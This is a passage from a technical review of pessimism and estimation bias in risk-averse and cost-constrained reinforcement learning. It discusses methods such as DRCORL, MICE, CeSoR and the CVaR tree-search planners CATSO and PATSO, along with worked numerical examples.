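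As further safeguards, DRCORL trains its cost critics to give higher estimates for the actions its policy prefers. It also trains a generative model to imitate the recorded behaviour and penalizes the policy for departing from that model, which keeps the agent near actions for which it has data.

Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL against six other offline methods on four simulated robots. They scaled costs so that a value below 1 meets the limit. DRCORL was the only method that met the limit on all four robots, with costs of 0.89, 0.00, 0.79 and 0.30. On the Walker2D robot, however, BCQ-Lag had both a higher reward (0.80 against 0.74) and a lower cost (0.07 against 0.30). The comparison doesn't show how much the ensemble contributed, because DRCORL used all its safeguards together.

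The paper also proves a limit on how far the policy's cost can exceed that of the recorded behaviour. This limit doesn't depend on the ensemble, but it is very loose. If each step costs at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, but the limit is about 1,400 even when the policy's divergence from the recorded behaviour is only 0.01.

### The dispute over strong pessimism

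Pessimism can reduce the agent's reward even when it works as intended. A policy whose true cost is 9 satisfies a limit of 10, but the agent rejects it if the upper bound on its cost is 11. In RACER's simulations, performance was best when the agent considered about the worst 10% of outcomes, and fell sharply when it considered only the worst 5% or less. Nauman and Cygan write that repeated pessimistic updates don't lead to the policy with the highest mean return unless the critics agree everywhere. When the training targets contain the penalty, bootstrapping can compound this loss from state to state, as it does with overestimates.

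An agent that avoids uncertain actions does not collect the data that would make it less uncertain. Lan and colleagues showed this with a choice between a certain reward of zero and a state with eight noisy actions. When the noisy actions were worth slightly more than zero on average, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, because overestimation drew it towards them. Double Q-learning, which underestimates, settled on a worse policy. When the noisy actions were worth slightly less than zero, double Q-learning was the fastest. Nauman and Cygan train an optimistic actor to explore and a pessimistic one to supply the training targets and the final policy. Across 30 simulated control tasks, their method learned faster and performed better than the standard algorithms they tested. Where exploration can cause real harm, the optimistic actor needs separate limits.

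Penalizing CVaR estimates for disagreement among critics can also count the same risk twice. Consider two actions with normal returns. One has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other a mean of 2.06 and a standard deviation of 2. Both have a 5% CVaR of −2.06. After 400 trials of each, the standard errors of their CVaR estimates are 0.12 and 0.25. If the critics' disagreement matched these errors, a penalty with β = 2 would score the second action 0.25 lower on average, despite its equal CVaR and higher mean. The second action's greater randomness lowers its CVaR and also increases its penalty. The larger penalty is reasonable while data are scarce, since the second estimate is less reliable, and the difference should shrink to 0.025 after 40,000 trials. The penalty double-counts risk if training noise keeps the critics in disagreement even after there are enough data to estimate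 both CVaRs accurately.

Defenders of pessimism reply that underestimating danger does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the agent must choose between a safe action that always returns 9 and one that appears to return 10 every time. If the second is equally safe, rejecting it loses 1 point. If it hides the 1% catastrophe, accepting it lowers the 5% CVaR from 9 to −12, a loss of 21 points. Wu and colleagues, and later Guo and colleagues, also point out that reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly, while a cost estimate must be accurate enough to compare with a limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds that overestimated costs spread less through bootstrapping, because the policy avoids those actions. But avoiding them can also make the errors last longer.

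This reply justifies some pessimism if the penalty falls on the dangerous action, but it may fall on a safe one. Suppose a familiar action has a true CVaR of −12 because of the 1% catastrophe, but the catastrophe has never occurred in the data, so all the critics give the action a CVaR of 10. An unfamiliar action always returns 12, and the critics' estimates for it average 12 with a standard deviation of 2. The agent values the unfamiliar action at 12 − 2β, so it takes that action when β is below 1. With β = 2, it values the unfamiliar action at 8 and takes the familiar one.

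## How large the error is in trained agents

How much pessimism an agent needs depends on how far it overestimates the actions it chooses. With a simulator, researchers can measure this by comparing the critic's predicted CVaR with the returns that the agent then receives. (The figures in this section's examples are original calculations unless a source is named.)

### Separating selection from other errors

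To isolate selection, the researchers need to test two actions in each state: the one that the agent selects and one drawn at random from those available. They can do this in four steps:

1. Freeze the trained critic and policy, and save a set of states that the agent visits.
2. In each state, record the predicted CVaR of both actions.
3. Restart the simulator from that state many times with each action, follow the frozen policy afterwards, and compute the CVaR of the returns.
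4. Subtract the measured CVaR from the predicted one, and average this gap over the states, separately for selected and random actions.

A positive gap means the action looks safer than it is. Both gaps include errors such as threshold bias, the effect of too few atoms, and errors passed back from later states, but only the selected action's gap includes the error from choosing an action for its high estimate. Subtracting the random action's gap from the selected action's gap therefore estimates how much error selection adds. The table applies this method to three earlier examples.

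| Example | Gap, selected action | Gap, random action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical normal actions, 400 trials each | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Ten actions with a 1% catastrophe, 100 trials each | 21.8 | 0.0 | 21.8 |
| Long chain of states with two equal actions, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

In the first two examples, the difference equals the selection bias. In the chain, selection causes the entire 10-point error, but the difference is only 1 point. Choices in later states raise both actions' estimates by 9 points, so the comparison measures only the effect of the choice in the current state.

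The random action can also be a poor control. A trained agent has usually tried its selected actions often and the others rarely. Suppose the critic overestimates unfamiliar actions by 3 points because it has little data on them, and selection raises the estimate of a familiar action by 1 point. The difference is then −2, so selection wrongly appears to make the agent cautious. One solution is to train a second critic on separate data for the same policy and subtract its prediction for the selected action from the first critic's. Errors that both critics make about that action cancel, which leaves the part due to chance. The method misses any overestimation that comes from selecting on those shared errors.

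The prediction and the rollouts must also refer to the same return. A critic trained on per-step CVaR can appear wrong when researchers compare it with whole episodes, as in the earlier gamble examples. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, avoid this mismatch by learning values for each combination of state and threshold. The predicted CVaR of the whole episode is the highest score over all thresholds, so researchers can compare it with whole-episode returns. But calculating the score involves dividing the learned value by α, so at α = 0.05 an error of 0.1 in the learned value shifts the predicted CVaR by 2 points. Taking the highest of several noisy scores also adds threshold bias.

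The accuracy of the measurement also depends on the number of rollouts. For normal returns with a standard deviation of 1, 400 rollouts measure an action's 5% CVaR with a standard error of 0.12, and averaging over 100 states reduces this to 0.012. Rare catastrophes require far more rollouts. If a catastrophe occurs once in 1,000 episodes, 400 rollouts will include none 67% of the time. The measured CVaR is then as optimistic as the prediction of a critic trained on data without the catastrophe, and the gap between the two looks close to zero.

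None of the experiments below compares selected actions with random ones in this way, so they don't give a general percentage for selection bias in trained agents. They do provide evidence about related errors.

### Expected cost in constrained agents

The most direct comparison of predictions with outcomes is for average cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* tests two standard methods for learning under a cost limit. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) allows only small policy changes at each update. PID Lagrangian puts a weight on cost and adjusts it according to the size, persistence and recent growth of the excess over the limit.

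During training, the researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost in the environments tested, as SAC-Lag did in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The paper plots the gaps as curves but doesn't give numerical values for each environment.

These gaps are errors in expected cost, not in CVaR, and the error in the tail can be much larger. If a critic underestimates the worst 5% of costs by 100 points and is correct about the rest, its mean is only 5 points too low.

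The paper attributes the underestimation to choosing actions by noisy cost estimates. Part of its argument is based on Q-learning, where the target uses the lowest estimated cost among the next actions. CPO and PID Lagrangian don't take this minimum, because their critics predict the current policy's cost from each state. The paper also argues that policy updates follow the critic's errors, which could happen in both methods. But as with SAC-Lag, a critic that lags behind the policy could produce the same gap. So could a critic that starts near zero and has to learn that costs are high, and the appendix notes that a randomly initialized critic is likely to start below the true value in high-cost regions. The experiment can't separate these causes without comparing selected actions with random ones.

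The paper's remedy is called MICE, for memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation. It works as follows:

1. The agent stores the states in which its most recent policy incurred a cost, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between them.
2. It compares each new state with the ten nearest stored states. The similarity to each is 0.001/(d² + 0.001), where d is the distance between them.
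3. It adds up the ten similarities and takes the square root. The result is an extra cost, which is high in places similar to those where the agent has been in danger.
4. The critic's target becomes the observed cost, plus β times the extra cost, plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

The similarity is 1 for an identical state and 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, so the extra cost falls quickly with distance. The multiplier β rises when the critic's previous estimate was below the costs observed in sampled episodes, and falls when the estimate was above them.

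MICE produced clearly higher cost estimates than the original methods, and the gap between estimated and measured costs approached zero. MICE raises the estimates by design because it adds a positive cost to the targets, so it is more informative that they did not end up far too high. On two navigation tasks, using the higher of two cost critics reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and MICE came closer to the measured costs.

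MICE also violated the cost limit less often than the methods it builds on, with similar or better rewards in most comparisons. The tests covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, and each method had six training runs of 10 million steps. On the running tasks, MICE stayed within the cost limit of 25 throughout training.

Higher cost estimates alone do not explain this improvement. When the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a fixed constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agents earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Where the extra cost applies also matters, so MICE may reduce violations partly by steering the agent away from known dangers, whether or not the critic had underestimated them.

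The correction also fades by design, because the formula for β includes the factor γⁿ at update n. This factor ensures that the estimates converge to the true costs under the assumptions of the paper's proof. With γ = 0.99, it is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so β would barely correct a critic that still underestimated costs at that point.

### The Guarded Maze

Other experiments have measured the CVaR that agents achieved without comparing it with the critic's prediction. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) tested several agents in a maze with two routes to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a guarded zone. A guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes a random number of points, averaging 32. The loss to the guard on the short route therefore averages only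 6.4 points over all episodes, but about 76 over the worst 5%. The short route has the better mean return, while the long route has the better 5% CVaR.

Two of the agents used a quantile critic and chose each action by the action's 5% CVaR. The first used CVaR only when acting, and its critic had been trained for an agent that maximizes the mean. Its average return was −32 and its 5% CVaR was −39. The second also used CVaR in training, and its average return and 5% CVaR were both −32.

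An agent that never reaches the target and never pays a guard gets exactly −32, which would explain the second result. The first result fits an agent that also failed to reach the target but paid a guard in about 1 episode out of 90. Such payments would lower the mean by only 0.35 points, but they would lower the 5% CVaR by 20 times as much. Reaching the target without meeting a guard earns at least −16, so both agents did much worse than they could have on the long route.

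These scores don't include the critics' predictions, so they can't show whether either critic overestimated the CVaR. The second agent's critic might have correctly predicted −32 for the agent's policy. The critic's estimation error would then be zero, even though the agent lost at least 16 points per episode through its choices.

For the first agent, the comparison would be misleading even with a perfect critic. Greenberg and colleagues point out that the critic's predictions depend on the policy used in training, so they become incorrect when the agent chooses later actions by a different rule. Here, the predictions are for an agent that later takes the short route, because that route maximizes the mean. If we ignore discounting, a perfect critic would predict a 5% CVaR of −61 or worse from the start (16 points for the target, minus at least 1 for steps and 76 for the guard). The agent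 achieved −39, so the prediction would be more than 20 points too pessimistic.

The agents may also have failed because they learned too little from successful episodes. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*, and demonstrate it with an agent that has no critic. Its algorithm, a CVaR policy gradient, runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst 5%. Early in training, about 10% of episodes reached the target by the long route, but these were never among the worst 5%. After about ten updates, the episodes in the worst 5% of most batches all scored −32. The algorithm learns from differences between these scores, so it could learn nothing from those batches.

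Once many episodes tie for the lowest score, the algorithm is unlikely to recover. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of all episodes tie, each batch has 400 episodes and α is 0.05, the chance of recovering within a million updates is below 1 in 10 million. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the same problem and adds an objective based on quantiles, which lets the agent learn from all episodes, including successful ones.

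Greenberg and colleagues argue that agents with quantile critics can fail in a similar way, because the lowest returns still direct the policy. Their method, CeSoR, starts by optimizing the mean and gradually lowers the risk level, while sampling difficult conditions more often. The agent trained with it learned to take the long route. Neither the changing risk level nor the extra sampling corrects overestimated CVaRs, so CeSoR's success suggests that the policy-gradient agent had lacked useful experience. It doesn't show why the two agents with critics failed.

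### Monte Carlo tree search

Planning experiments come closer to measuring errors in CVaR itself. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures from the current state and keeps statistics for the actions it tries. Standard versions store only average returns. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two versions that store return distributions. CATSO uses a grid of possible values, and PATSO stores the values it has observed, merging close ones to save memory.

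Both methods favour actions with a high CVaR during the search, but add a bonus for rarely tried ones. At the end, they drop the bonus and choose the root action with the highest estimated CVaR. This final choice is subject to the optimizer's curse, because the same simulations provide both the ranking and the estimates.

Trinh and colleagues compared the two new methods with three ordinary planners on five problems, using 50 random seeds and between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations. They report three measures. The *CVaR gap* is the best achievable per-step CVaR minus the planner's estimate at the root. The *rollout CVaR* is calculated over whole episodes. With 200 evaluation episodes, it depends on the worst 10 at α = 0.05 and the worst 50 at α = 0.25. The *catastrophe count* is the number of those episodes that include a disaster such as bankruptcy or a fall from a cliff. They plot the gap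 against the number of simulations and give values for the final simulation count. The table shows the gap and the rollout CVaR for the two new methods and UCT, one of the ordinary planners.

| Problem | α | Gap: UCT | Gap: CATSO | Gap: PATSO | Rollout CVaR: UCT | Rollout CVaR: CATSO | Rollout CVaR: PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | 0.25 | 12.000 | 0.020 | 0.000 | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
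| Autonomous Vehicle | 0.05 | 7.574 | 1.428 | 5.059 | −31.7 | −31.4 | −28.2 |
| Risky Shortcut | 0.05 | 20.000 | 0.528 | 2.748 | −14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Betting Game | 0.25 | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.008 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 |
| Guarded Maze (another version) | 0.25 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.033 | −0.132 | −0.042 | −0.039 |

The rollout CVaR measures the quality of the policy. The gap, as defined, measures an estimation error, but relative to the best policy instead of the chosen one. It can be split into two parts:

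gap = (best CVaR − chosen action's true CVaR) − (estimate − chosen action's true CVaR).

The first part is regret and the second is overestimation, so the gap can be small even when both are large. Suppose the best action has a CVaR of 2, and the planner chooses an action that it estimates at 2 but whose true CVaR is −10. The gap is zero, but regret and overestimation are both 12.

The root estimate can also differ from the chosen action's estimate because it averages the estimates of all root actions, weighted by how often the planner tried them. If the planner gives 95% of its simulations to an action it estimates at 2 and the rest to one it estimates at −10, the root estimate is 1.4. The gap can therefore be positive even when the planner overestimates the action it chooses.

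For the ordinary planners, the published gaps seem to measure policy quality instead. In Risky Treasure, the safe action gives a reward of 2, and the risky one gives 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. The risky action's mean reward is 194, so a planner that estimates means would have a gap of about −192. The published gap is 12, which is the best CVaR of 2 minus the risky action's CVaR of −10. The ordinary planners' gaps may therefore not be comparable with those of the new methods.

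The gap is also a poor guide to which of the two new methods acts more safely. Their rollout CVaRs differ on three problems, and on all three the method with the smaller gap has the worse CVaR. In Autonomous Vehicle, CATSO's gap is less than a third of PATSO's, but its rollout CVaR is hardly better than UCT's. CATSO also averaged 3.4 severe-cost episodes out of 200, while PATSO had none.

Autonomous Vehicle allows a rough comparison of prediction and outcome. The safest roads always cost 4 per move, and an episode lasts at most seven moves. If the best route uses seven of these roads and costs are not discounted, its CVaR is −28, close to PATSO's rollout result. Subtracting the gaps from −28 gives root estimates of about −29.4 for CATSO and −33.1 for PATSO. CATSO's estimate is then about 2 points better than its rollout CVaR, and PATSO's is about 5 points worse.

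Averaging over root actions can only lower the root estimate relative to the chosen action's estimate. For a fixed route with independent costs, per-step CVaR is also never more favourable than whole-episode CVaR, so neither difference explains why CATSO's estimate is too favourable. Possible explanations include selection, the limited precision of CATSO's grid, and later moves in the rollouts that differ from those assumed in the search.

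More simulations should reduce the estimation error. Trinh and colleagues prove that, for a fixed-depth search in which each state has a single best action, and under some further conditions, the expected absolute error of the root estimate after n simulations is at most proportional to 1/√n. Quadrupling the number of simulations therefore halves the bound. CATSO's grid adds an error proportional to its spacing divided by α, which more simulations do not remove. The bound covers both overestimates and underestimates, and it doesn't separate the error caused by selecting actions by their estimates from other errors.

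A small extension of the experiment would measure the error of the choice itself. The researchers could record the CVaR estimate for each root action and run fresh rollouts for every root action, with the search's rule for later moves and its definition of CVaR. The Betting Game has nine root actions, so this would take 1,800 evaluation episodes per seed instead of 200.
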